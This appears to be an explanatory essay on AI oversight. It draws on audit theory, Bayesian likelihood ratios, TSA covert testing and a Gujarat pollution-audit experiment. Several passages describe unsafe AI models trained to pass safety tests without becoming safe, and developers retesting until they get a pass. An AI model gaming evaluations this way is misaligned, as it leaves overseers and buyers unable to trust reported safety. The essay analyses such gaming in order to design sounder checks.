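# Designing AI oversight that tracks trustworthiness instead of manufacturing trust

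## Trust, trustworthiness and what a passed check can show

AI oversight means checking artificial intelligence systems, and the organizations that build and use them, against some standard of safety, fairness or accuracy. Oversight mechanisms include developers' tests of their own models before release, bias audits of hiring software by outside firms, human review of a program's decisions, and safety cases, in which engineers argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of these mechanisms end in a verdict, which people who had no part in the checking then act on. A hospital may buy the system, a regulator may allow it onto the market, or a patient may follow its advice.

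A chatbot can pass a safety test because it is safe or because the test is too easy. Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot passed a safety test by refusing all of a thousand requests for help in making a poison. The chatbot may refuse such requests however users word them. Or the requests may have been so blunt that almost any chatbot would refuse them, including one that gives in as soon as the user calls the request a chemistry exercise. The announcement would be the same in both cases, and customers who read it would probably feel safer in both. Whether they have reason to feel safer depends on how a dangerous chatbot would have done on the same requests, which the announcement omits.

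### An attitude and a fact

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on a person, institution or system. Trustworthiness is a fact about whether that person, institution or system is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on trust and hardly mentions trustworthiness. This is partly because trust is easy to measure with polls. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, for example, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls measure attitudes, which need not follow the evidence. O'Neill illustrated the confusion by disputing the kind of marketing claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

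Trustworthiness is much harder to establish. People who intend to cheat have to hide it, because a false promise gains them nothing if everyone can see through it. So anyone looking for signs of honesty has to allow for cheats who try to fake them.

Trust is valuable to the person who places it only when it is well placed. O'Neill pointed out that trust in the wrong party is valuable to swindlers. The British Academy briefing note she later wrote with James Bardrick, *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), aims for both well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. In it, she observed that more trust would hardly have helped the clients of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions of dollars. Bardrick, then head of the bank Citi in the UK, described his bank's "ultimate goal" in the same note as a set of desired reputations with its stakeholders. He agreed that a bank has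 to earn its reputation. But a reputation is what other people believe about an organization, and an organization that makes it the final goal will be tempted by anything that produces those beliefs.

Writing about AI has the same bias towards increasing trust. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) reviewed roughly 100 AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies. Most of those that discuss trust treat it as something to build, gain or increase, usually on the grounds that people will not otherwise adopt the technology. Only a few warn against blind or excessive trust. Reinhardt also noted that the guidelines contain little about the person doing the trusting, as though a developer could create trust alone.

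Good engineering would not always make trust appropriate either. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that a person may be right to distrust a system because of its setting, if there is good reason to think that someone is using it against that person's interests. For example, tenants should be wary of a program that their landlord uses to find grounds for evicting them, even if the program is accurate.

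### What audits are supposed to do

In an audit, someone examines an organization or system against a standard and reports the result to others. O'Neill thinks audits are only indirectly connected to trust, though people often say audits exist to produce it. An audit done well can "support and reveal trustworthiness and untrustworthiness", and people can then use what it reveals to decide whether to trust. In her view, an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having.

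O'Neill gives accountability two purposes. One is to improve conduct. Managers have a reason to keep the accounts straight because they know there will be unwanted consequences if the auditors qualify them, that is, sign them only with a stated reservation. The other is to help outsiders decide where to place trust. Investors look for a clean audit, and English parents read the reports of the schools inspectorate, Ofsted. A system of accountability can fail at either purpose. Some create perverse incentives, and O'Neill cites school assessment in England, where the pressure to do well on the measures distorted the education they were meant to measure. The accounting scholar Michael Power had already developed a general critique of auditing along related lines. Other systems may improve conduct but still give outsiders nothing they can use.

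In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill went further and claimed that public trust had fallen during decades of stricter accountability, which suggested to her that the remedy was wrong. That evidence is weak, because in O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) she read the polls as showing little change in recent years, and she herself holds that polls of trust are a poor guide to whether accountability works.

Audits also reassure people, an effect that O'Neill's two purposes leave out. An oversight mechanism may improve the system, inform people about it, or reassure them, and any of these can happen without the others. If a developer tests a system in private, finds a fault and repairs it, the system improves and nobody outside learns anything. If a newspaper publishes an accurate table of error rates, readers are better informed even if none of the systems change, and some readers will be less reassured than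 before. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes how reassurance could come alone under European law, because people may trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved in its decisions, even if that human has little or no effect on the outcome. A developer who installed an ineffective human overseer might therefore raise trust, at least for a while. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls measures designed mainly to make people feel more secure "security theater".

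People ought to feel reassured about a system that deserves it. But reassurance is the effect a company notices first, in sales and in the press, and it does not show whether the other two effects have occurred.

### How much a pass shows

The informing effect has an exact measure, which comes from Bayes' rule in probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | meets the standard) / P(pass | does not meet the standard)

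Odds are a probability written as a ratio. If 90% of models are safe, the odds that a given model is safe are 9 to 1. Prior odds are the odds before the check, and posterior odds are the odds after a pass. The likelihood ratio is the share of good systems that pass divided by the share of bad systems that pass (the rate of false passes). When it equals 1, good and bad systems pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a system is good, however much work went into the check.

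In a hypothetical population of 1,000 AI models, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Test A passes all the safe models and 95% of the unsafe ones. Test B passes 80% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass (of 900) | 900 | 720 |
| Unsafe models that pass (of 100) | 95 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.05 | 8 |
| Chance that a model which passed is safe | 90.5% | 98.6% |
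| Chance that a model taken at random passes | 99.5% | 73% |

Before any test, a model has a 90% chance of being safe. A pass on test A moves that chance by half a percentage point. A pass on test B multiplies the odds that the model is safe by eight, from 9 to 1 up to 72 to 1, and cuts the chance that it is unsafe from one in ten to about one in seventy.

Test A is worth running because all five models that fail it are unsafe, so a failure settles the matter. A pass, however, carries almost no information. Test B has the opposite weakness, since 180 of the 270 models that fail it are safe. The developers of those 180 models would have a fair complaint. A regulator that relied on test B alone would stop nine tenths of the unsafe models but also hold back a fifth of the safe ones.

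A developer that doesn't know whether its model is safe has a 99.5% chance of passing test A and a 73% chance of passing test B. If it knows the model is safe, the chances are 100% and 80%, and if it knows the model is unsafe, they are 95% and 10%. So if developers can choose the test and the public treats every pass alike, they all have reason to choose test A, even though passing it shows less. Choosing the weaker test therefore doesn't show that a developer believes its model is unsafe. Honest developers also have an incentive to choose it, though a smaller one than dishonest developers have.

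The incentive can reverse if buyers can tell the tests apart. Suppose they buy a model only if they are at least 95% sure it is safe. Passing test A then leads to no sales. With test B, a developer has an 80% chance of making sales if its model is safe and a 10% chance if it is unsafe.

The likelihood ratio depends on the whole testing procedure, including what happens to bad results. Suppose a developer can take test B up to three times, with fresh questions each time, and publishes a pass if it gets one. If the attempts are independent, 99.2% of safe models and 27.1% of unsafe ones will get a published pass, and the likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 3.7. With ten attempts it is about 1.5, and a pass on the strict test raises a 90% probability that the model is safe only to about 93%. A reader who sees only the questions and the final score can't detect the repeated attempts, so it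 matters who runs a check and whether they must report every attempt.

Combining many weak tests does not help much either. It would take about forty independent passes on test A to match one pass on test B. Tests that miss the same faults are not independent, so in practice the number would be higher.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, but the conclusion also depends on how likely the reader thought the model was to be safe before seeing the result. If only one model in ten were safe, a pass on test B would leave the chance of safety at 47%. In practice, the numbers in the formula aren't given. The false-pass rate is especially hard to find, because estimating it requires systems that are known to be bad, and developers seldom disclose those. For most of the checks that people rely on, the ratio is a matter of argument and rough estimate. Even so, the formula shows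 what to look for. Press releases most often leave out how often bad systems pass the same check.

### Warranted trust and signs that are hard to copy

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) reach much the same requirement by starting from the user's trust. On their account, a user trusts an AI model when the user accepts being vulnerable to what it does, in the belief that it will keep to some "contract". The contract is whatever the user counts on the model to do, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. It may be implicit, but they ask anyone who discusses trust in a model to spell it out. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

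Under this definition, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Interface and accuracy may well be correlated, since a developer with a large budget can pay for both. But if someone crippled the model behind the same screen, the user would trust it as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted. This holds even if the model happens to be excellent, in which case the user is lucky not to be let down. Researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

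The same experiment works on test A. If an unsafe model replaces a safe one, it still passes 95 times in 100, and readers keep whatever confidence they drew from the pass. For an evaluation to deserve trust, Jacovi and colleagues require that a model can pass it only if it is capable of keeping the contract, which amounts to a false-pass rate of zero. No real test achieves this, and the likelihood ratio can be read as a measure of how far a test falls short. They also require that the test data represent the conditions of use, that those conditions not shift much over time, and that the score capture the contract. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, no system can satisfy all of them, and a pass on one may be poor evidence about another.

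The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand, which she calls severe testing. In her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the test would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. This account evaluates a test's capacity to find errors without using prior probabilities, so it would not produce the 98.6% figure. Test A finds an unsafe model 5% of the time and test B 90% of the time, and on these numbers both approaches rank test B higher.

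Neither approach, as stated so far, accounts for a subject that tries to pass the test without being trustworthy. *Trust as Type Detection*, by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta (2001), addresses this problem. In their account, a person deciding whether to trust must tell trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones, but can see only signs of trustworthiness. A sign is evidence only if impostors cannot easily copy it.

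Copying raises the false-pass rate in the formula. Suppose test B becomes well known, a pass becomes valuable, and developers start training their models on similar questions. Unsafe models learn to give the right answers on the test without becoming safe elsewhere. Their pass rate climbs from 10% to 60%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.3. A pass now raises the probability that a model is safe from 90% to only 92%, even though the test's name and questions haven't changed.

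How far copying goes depends partly on the people doing the checking. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) builds a game-theoretic model in which mimics choose whether to imitate and their targets choose how hard to look. In the model, moderately accurate detection can keep mimicry quite rare even when the stakes are extreme. The equilibrium rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. Ticket inspection illustrates why. If almost every passenger pays, inspection is a waste of effort and the inspectors slacken. Fare-dodging then rises until inspection is worthwhile again, and settles at about that point. The model was not built for AI audits and may not carry over neatly. If it does, the number of empty passes in circulation will depend less on how badly developers want one than on how much effort buyers and regulators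 are willing to put into reading them.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

All of this assumes that the word "trustworthy" can apply to an AI system. The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020) denies this in *In AI We Trust*. On his analysis, someone who trusts another party to do something has confidence in that party, believes it is competent, and is vulnerable if things go wrong. AI systems can meet those conditions, but trust also involves a belief about motives and the possibility of betrayal. Someone whose elevator is out of order, or whose dog has torn up the couch, is disappointed, though it would be strange to feel betrayed. Some accounts of trust require goodwill, which means the trusted party must care that others are counting on it, while others require a moral commitment, which means it must be a proper target of blame. Ryan argues that AI systems meet neither requirement.

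That leaves prediction from past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him to keep doing so, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. Ryan also worries, on practical grounds, that calling a machine trustworthy draws responsibility away from the companies that make and use it. He would say "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for people and organizations.

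*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that Ryan applies expectations from relations between people to a very different kind of relation without showing that they belong there, when other accounts of trust, such as the contractual one, are available. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* defends Ryan's side. It argues that trust between people exists to help them cope with being vulnerable to one another, and that it can do so because the trusted person responds to being trusted. On this view, that function makes human trust the right standard, and narrow AI (AI built for particular tasks) cannot respond in the required way.

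Purves, Sturm and Madock seek a middle position in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They note that existing accounts tend either to reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents or to reduce it to mere reliability. Their proposal treats an AI system as part of the institution that uses it, and calls the system trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally relevant facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. The last condition is unusual because it makes openness to checking part of trustworthiness, so a competent and responsive system whose record is secret would not qualify.

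In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025), Zanotti argues that AI systems should be trustworthy but that getting people to trust them should not be the aim. The abstract, reproduced on a page from the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives three reasons. Trust is psychological and responds to many things besides a system's actual trustworthiness. Some common ways of fostering it are ethically questionable. Trust may also lead people to rely on systems without monitoring them, although the risks are not negligible and in many cases are largely unknown.

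This dispute matters less for judging oversight than its participants suggest. If Ryan is right, systems can still be more or less reliable, and a check can be good or bad at detecting that. The formula still applies unchanged, because meeting a standard does not require goodwill. Ryan was also writing about narrow AI and set general AI aside as speculative, so the argument does not automatically transfer to the general-purpose models now in use. The point that both the model and the company need checking does carry over. A test can show how a model behaves, but not whether the company ran the test ten times and published the best result. On every view in the dispute, that kind of honesty belongs to people and organizations.

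Zanotti's last point is harder to accept because it applies even to well-placed trust. A hospital that stops checking its diagnostic system because it has good evidence that the system works will be slow to notice if the system gets worse. O'Neill wants people to place trust well, while Zanotti would prefer that they not place it at all. These positions are close if trusting a system well includes continuing to check it. But in that case, reassuring people can do harm even when the system is trustworthy, because they may stop checking.

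### Evidence that only experts can read

O'Neill herself raises the remaining objection, which is that excellent evidence can still be useless to the person who needs it. Her example is the informed-consent form in medicine, which is so long and technical that many patients sign without understanding it. The doctors are very likely trustworthy and the form protects them from liability, but they might have earned more trust with a short, honest explanation. Simplified evidence can also mislead. A league table that ranks schools by exam passes is easy to read, but it treats a pass in any subject as worth the same, which few people believe. Publishing everything doesn't solve the problem either. As O'Neill and Bardrick put it, transparency only places material in the public domain, where people with little time or background knowledge may be unable to find, follow or assess it.

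Suppose that half of all developers use the invented test A and half use test B, and that an ordinary buyer sees only the word "passed". An expert who knows that a model passed test B can put the chance that it is safe at 98.6%, but the buyer, who has to average over the two tests, can only put it at 93.9%. Most of the information from test B is lost. Developers also do better with test A when buyers cannot tell the tests apart, so the share using test B is likely to shrink, which pulls the buyer's figure down toward 90.5%. Evidence that the public cannot interpret therefore leaves the public uninformed and removes the reward for producing good evidence.

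O'Neill did not think that separating the audiences, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", would solve this. She asked for accountability that gives non-experts evidence they can use, and left the design to each field. In practice, most people rely on someone who can read the evidence. Jacovi and colleagues call this evaluation by proxy and point out that it brings back the ordinary question of whether to trust a person, in this case the expert.

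Laypeople can at least partly judge whether an auditor is trustworthy. O'Neill's intelligent shopper knows little about computers and relies on the specification, the brand and the guarantee. The equivalents for an auditor are who chose it, who pays it, what it loses if it is wrong, and how often it fails anyone. A reader can learn a lot from the failure rate without seeing any of the test questions. If 10% of models are unsafe and an auditor passes 99.5% of all models, then at least 95% of the unsafe ones pass. The reader does need some independent idea of how common unsafe models are, because an auditor whose clients are nearly all safe would also have a high pass rate.

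## Airport checkpoints and the idea of security theater

Investigators can count false passes at airports directly by hiding a fake bomb in a bag, carrying it to a checkpoint and seeing whether anyone stops them. US officials have long run such tests on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001 to screen passengers and baggage. Researchers test AI audits in a similar way, by planting known flaws in a model.

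### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, distinguishes the reality of security from the feeling of it. The reality depends on how likely each threat is and how much a countermeasure reduces that likelihood. Security theater mainly affects the feeling, which is a psychological reaction to the threats and countermeasures. A person can feel more or less safe than they are.

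He told Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that he invented the term to describe the TSA. He thinks the changes that most improved aircraft security after the attacks of September 11, 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. He thinks that taking off shoes, scanning laptops separately and limiting liquids make nobody safer. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver, disagrees. He says that passengers may not realize a hijacking is under way, and that the next attackers could bring guns or explosives. Rahmanan adds that a locked cockpit doesn't protect against a bomb in the cabin.

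The TSA defended its record by pointing to the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year, including a knife inside a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. The number of items officers find doesn't show how many they miss.

### What undercover testers carried through

On June 1, 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a tester set off the metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, attributed the figure to officials briefed on a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department.

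So the number comes from a leak, and the official record is much thinner. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Inspector General John Roth (2016) confirmed that the tests took place and that the results are classified as Secret. He could tell the senators only that the results were "troubling and disappointing". He also said that the TSA had drawn up 22 major corrective actions, of which 21 were still open, though he was satisfied with its response so far.

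Seventy tests is a small sample, but the result is so lopsided that the sample size matters little. If the tests were representative of such attempts, the true detection rate is probably between 1% and 12%. If nearly all harmless passengers get through, clearing such a checkpoint has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, roughly the same as the invented test A.

The testers may have been unusually hard to catch. John Pistole, who then headed the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that they knew the agency's protocols exactly and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. If so, the rate of 67 in 70 overstates an ordinary attacker's chances of getting through. His argument is fair for cleverly built devices but less convincing for a bomb taped to someone's back, which a pat-down ought to find.

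The inspector general ran another round of undercover tests in 2017. Bannister (2017), in *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%*, called the new figure a dramatic improvement on the 95% failure rate reported two years earlier. The public finding was again vaguer, mentioning only vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. According to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, the failure rate came from a source quoted by ABC News. Two leaked percentages are poor evidence of improvement, since the second set of tests may have been easier.

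The public evidence about checked bags is firmer. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office told the House that its covert tests had shown no improvement since 2009, although the TSA had spent $540 million on screening equipment and $11 million on training. The TSA also had no process for determining why its equipment failed a test.

### Checking the covert tests

The TSA also runs covert tests on itself. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined tests run by two TSA offices and found only one office's tests reliable.

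Security Operations ran the unreliable tests, which checked whether screeners followed procedure. Staff at each airport conducted most of them with locally recruited testers. Headquarters teams then repeated some of the same scenarios. Screeners were less likely to recognize the visiting testers, so a large gap between the two detection rates suggested a problem with the airport's own tests.

GAO compared the detection rates found by headquarters teams and airport teams, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed to within the margin that the TSA allowed. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams' rates were lower by more than that margin in all three six-month periods. The rates and the margin are secret.

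Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO's staff observed and failed many of the headquarters-run ones. The staff saw likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests, which may have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials hid the threat items in the same bag every time. About 80 airport teams bought some of the parts for their fake bombs and test bags themselves, so the difficulty of the tests varied between airports.

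The TSA had reason to expect this. In 2015 a contractor repeated the airports' tests and found that screeners did worse. The headquarters teams were part of the agency's response, but the TSA kept sending the airports' figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of screener performance.

In fiscal year 2018 the TSA began to judge airport security directors partly on whether the detection rate in their own tests was close to the rate in tests by a headquarters team. That gave directors a reason to make their own tests harder, since an inflated score now counted against them. But the TSA told directors about the headquarters team's visits beforehand, so a director could also have closed the gap by warning screeners. GAO did not report any case of this.

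Inspection, the office that GAO found reliable, did more to keep its tests secret. It told the airport's security director only just before a test began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread. Experts at headquarters designed every fake weapon and had testers conceal it the same way each time. The office chose airports at random and set its rules for discarding data before testing started, so nobody could drop inconvenient results later. GAO based its favorable judgment on the only two reports that Inspection had completed under this process.

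A covert test can also look for the wrong thing. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios that used the PreCheck lanes, where passengers the agency considers low-risk get lighter screening. Only one of the 30 covert test scenarios that the TSA's Security Operations used in fiscal year 2017 involved a PreCheck lane. Security Operations officials chose scenarios mainly by professional judgment and did not consult the risk assessment.

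### What happened to the findings

Even a sound test improves security only if someone acts on the result. In 2015 the TSA set up a process for fixing weaknesses across the agency, and the agency's Inspection office submitted nine. By September 2018, the process had not formally resolved any of them. The TSA had taken between four and seven months to name an office responsible for three of them.

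That record is a little less damning than it sounds. The TSA closed one of the nine weaknesses because the office concerned had changed its policy separately. Only three of the nine directly concerned the screening of passengers and bags, and the agency had temporary measures in place for some weaknesses. But GAO had already found in 2008 that the TSA lacked a systematic way to make sure anyone considered the recommendations from covert tests. In June 2019, two months after its new report, GAO told Congress that the TSA's process had still not closed any of the nine.

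GAO made nine recommendations and now lists all of them as closed and implemented. The TSA's own review went further than GAO's, concluding that neither the airport tests nor the headquarters tests were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 the TSA introduced a replacement, Index Testing, with specially trained teams, standardized test items and a nationally representative sample of airports. It also set a 60-day deadline for naming an office to deal with each weakness, and said it would take overdue cases to the head of the agency. These changes improved the procedure, but GAO's entries give no detection rates, so they do not show whether screeners now catch more.

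More recently, a result went unused because DHS restricted who could see it. In 2025 DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on. The inspector general's staff found that many of the full-body scanners could not effectively detect threats hidden in shoes, and alerted the office of the DHS secretary, Kristi Noem, that August, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. DHS then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The TSA was supposed to fix the scanners but had been unable to discuss the finding with the inspector general's staff. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* recounts that Noem testified that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

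The recommendations were still open in April, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. In November the new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the policy had never put travelers at risk, while a congressman called a classified briefing on it "very concerning" (Stepheny Price, Fox News, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). Travelers cannot tell who is right because the evidence is secret.

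### Schneier's defense of theater

Schneier's 2007 essay is mostly a defense of security theater. While visiting friends in the hospital, he noticed that their newborn wore a radio-tagged ankle bracelet that would set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby out of the maternity ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, with some four million births a year, or about 1 in 375,000 births. The current risk was even lower, mostly because of education programs at hospitals. By comparison, 1 baby in 145 died in infancy.

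The bracelets therefore guarded against a very small risk. Schneier thought hospitals used them mainly to reassure mothers, who had to watch staff take their babies away for tests. A mother's fear is natural but much greater than the risk justifies, and a cheap bracelet brings it closer to what she would feel if she judged the risk correctly.

Schneier makes the same argument about the seals that drug companies put on over-the-counter medicines in the 1980s, after some widely reported poisonings. A poisoner can get past a seal with a syringe, but poisonings were very rare and the public was badly frightened. After September 11, National Guard troops stood in airports with unloaded guns. They added nothing to checkpoint security, but Schneier still thinks posting them was probably right, to reassure people that it was safe to fly. Excessive fear can itself be dangerous. Glaskowsky (2008),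 in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, notes that frightened people may avoid flying even when the alternatives are riskier.

Schneier adds that the bracelets also protect hospitals from lawsuits, a less noble benefit. A hospital without them could show a jury the abduction rates, but a weeping mother's testimony could outweigh those statistics.

He does not think this excuses most security theater. It takes money and time and limits freedom, and he thinks it is not worth it most of the time. Politicians and companies usually use it to make people feel safer without doing the hard work of protecting them.

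At a 2008 talk by Schneier, Glaskowsky reports, an audience member objected that if the real danger grew, people would still feel safe and would underestimate the threat. The bracelet, for example, would calm a mother just as well if abductions became a hundred times more common, so by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, her trust is unwarranted even while the ward is safe. People also stop noticing such measures. While telling the story of the drug seals, Schneier broke the seal on a bottle of water and did not see the connection until Glaskowsky pointed it out.

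The defense of security theater is strongest where someone measures the danger separately and is willing to tell people when it rises. A hospital can do this, because parents notice a missing baby whether or not it wore a bracelet. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that a few years without one show little about whether checkpoints work, which is why covert tests matter so much at airports.

### Detection and deterrence

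Jeffrey Price points out in the TSA's defense that covert tests measure how often screeners catch someone who tries to bring a weapon through, but not how many people never try because they expect to be caught. The government introduced universal screening of passengers and carry-on bags in January 1973, and hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Rahmanan notes that screening was not the only cause, but Price argues that even the crude checks of that time deterred attackers.

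Deterrence could in principle matter more than detection. Suppose that one checkpoint misses half of all attackers and faces 20 attempts, while another misses nine in ten but looks so forbidding that only two people try. On average, ten attackers get past the first and fewer than two get past the second, but the first would still score much higher on a covert test.

But attackers, like passengers, respond to how strict a checkpoint seems, and a headline that 67 of 70 testers got through could undo much of the effect. This is a reason to keep test results secret. Secrecy also prevents passengers from finding out whether their confidence is justified, and in the case of the shoe scanners it kept the finding from the agency that had to act on it.

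## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Airport screeners and the people who test them mostly work for the government, but in many other fields the checker is a private firm chosen and paid by the organization it checks. Financial auditors, certifiers of food suppliers and verifiers of carbon credits usually work this way. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, so it has a reason to pass what it should fail. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They measured how many false passes this arrangement produced there and what happened when they changed it.

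### Auditors who worked for the plants

The board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants and has never had enough inspectors for them. In 1995 farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

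The court tried to keep the auditors honest. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor that filed false reports. It could also close a plant that broke the limits or have its electricity cut off. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the plants lost their utilities at least once. A truthful report of excess pollution could therefore lead to large losses for a plant.

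But the plants still hired and paid the auditors, and the prices were so low that many auditors can't have been doing all the work. Taking all the readings and having a laboratory analyze them cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, and most plants in the study made textiles. Plants under this system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300.

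Unlike security theater, the audits reassured no one involved, not even the regulator. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Manufacturers went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board did nothing with them. The High Court refused in 2010 and, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), ordered the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives of the office".

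### Four changes for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor that the researchers drew at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat measurement, but the visits were unannounced.

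In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the repeat readings, so that different pollutants were on the same scale. They averaged the results to score each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

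Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If the fee had gone up without repeat measurements, auditors could have kept the extra money or given part of it back to the plant. Repeat measurements would have done little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors would have kept winning clients by being known as lenient. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old market price could not have afforded to take the measurements.

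Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules. The researchers had not warned the auditors there that this could happen, and they kept the results from the board. The repeat readings gave the researchers a fairly independent measure of actual pollution under both systems.

### What a pass was worth under the old rules

The clearest results concern particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

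The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. An innocent cause, such as plants spending only as much on filters as the law required or a regulator setting the limit at a level most plants already met, would have produced the cluster in both. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Measuring costs money, so auditors seem to have written down a figure just below the limit by default, and a plant with excellent filters could get the same report as one with none.

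These figures are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio from real data. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 59 broke it, and auditors reported 7 violations. If all 7 were real, then all 41 compliant plants passed, and so did 52 of the 59 violators, or 88%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.13. A pass would raise the board's estimate of the chance that a plant complied from 41% to 44% (41 of the 93 plants that passed).

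Even that is generous to the auditors. If three of the seven plants they reported had actually been within the limit, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1, and a pass would have carried almost no information.

The auditors may not deserve all the blame. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters or turned down their boilers for the day, whereas the repeat visits were unannounced. Some of the 52 false passes may therefore have been accurate readings from an unusually clean day. Those readings still wouldn't help anyone who relied on the audit, since the plant would be over the limit on other days. But the low prices and the cluster of readings under the limit suggest that auditors invented many of the numbers. Advance notice also can't easily explain the difference between the two systems, because plants had it under both.

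### More truthful readings, from the same auditors

The combined readings for all air and water pollutants are better for comparing the old and new rules. These figures count individual readings, not plants, so they don't match the particulate figures. Under the old rules, 84.5% of the auditors' own readings were within the legal limit, but only 55.7% of repeat readings were. The gap of about 29 percentage points is the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 points, or about 80%.

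The table shows how informative a pass was under each system, based on these estimates and again assuming that every violation the auditors reported was real.

| All pollutants, single readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, by repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the limit, by the auditor's report | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations that passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7.1 |
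| Chance that a reading which passed was within the limit | 66% | 92% |

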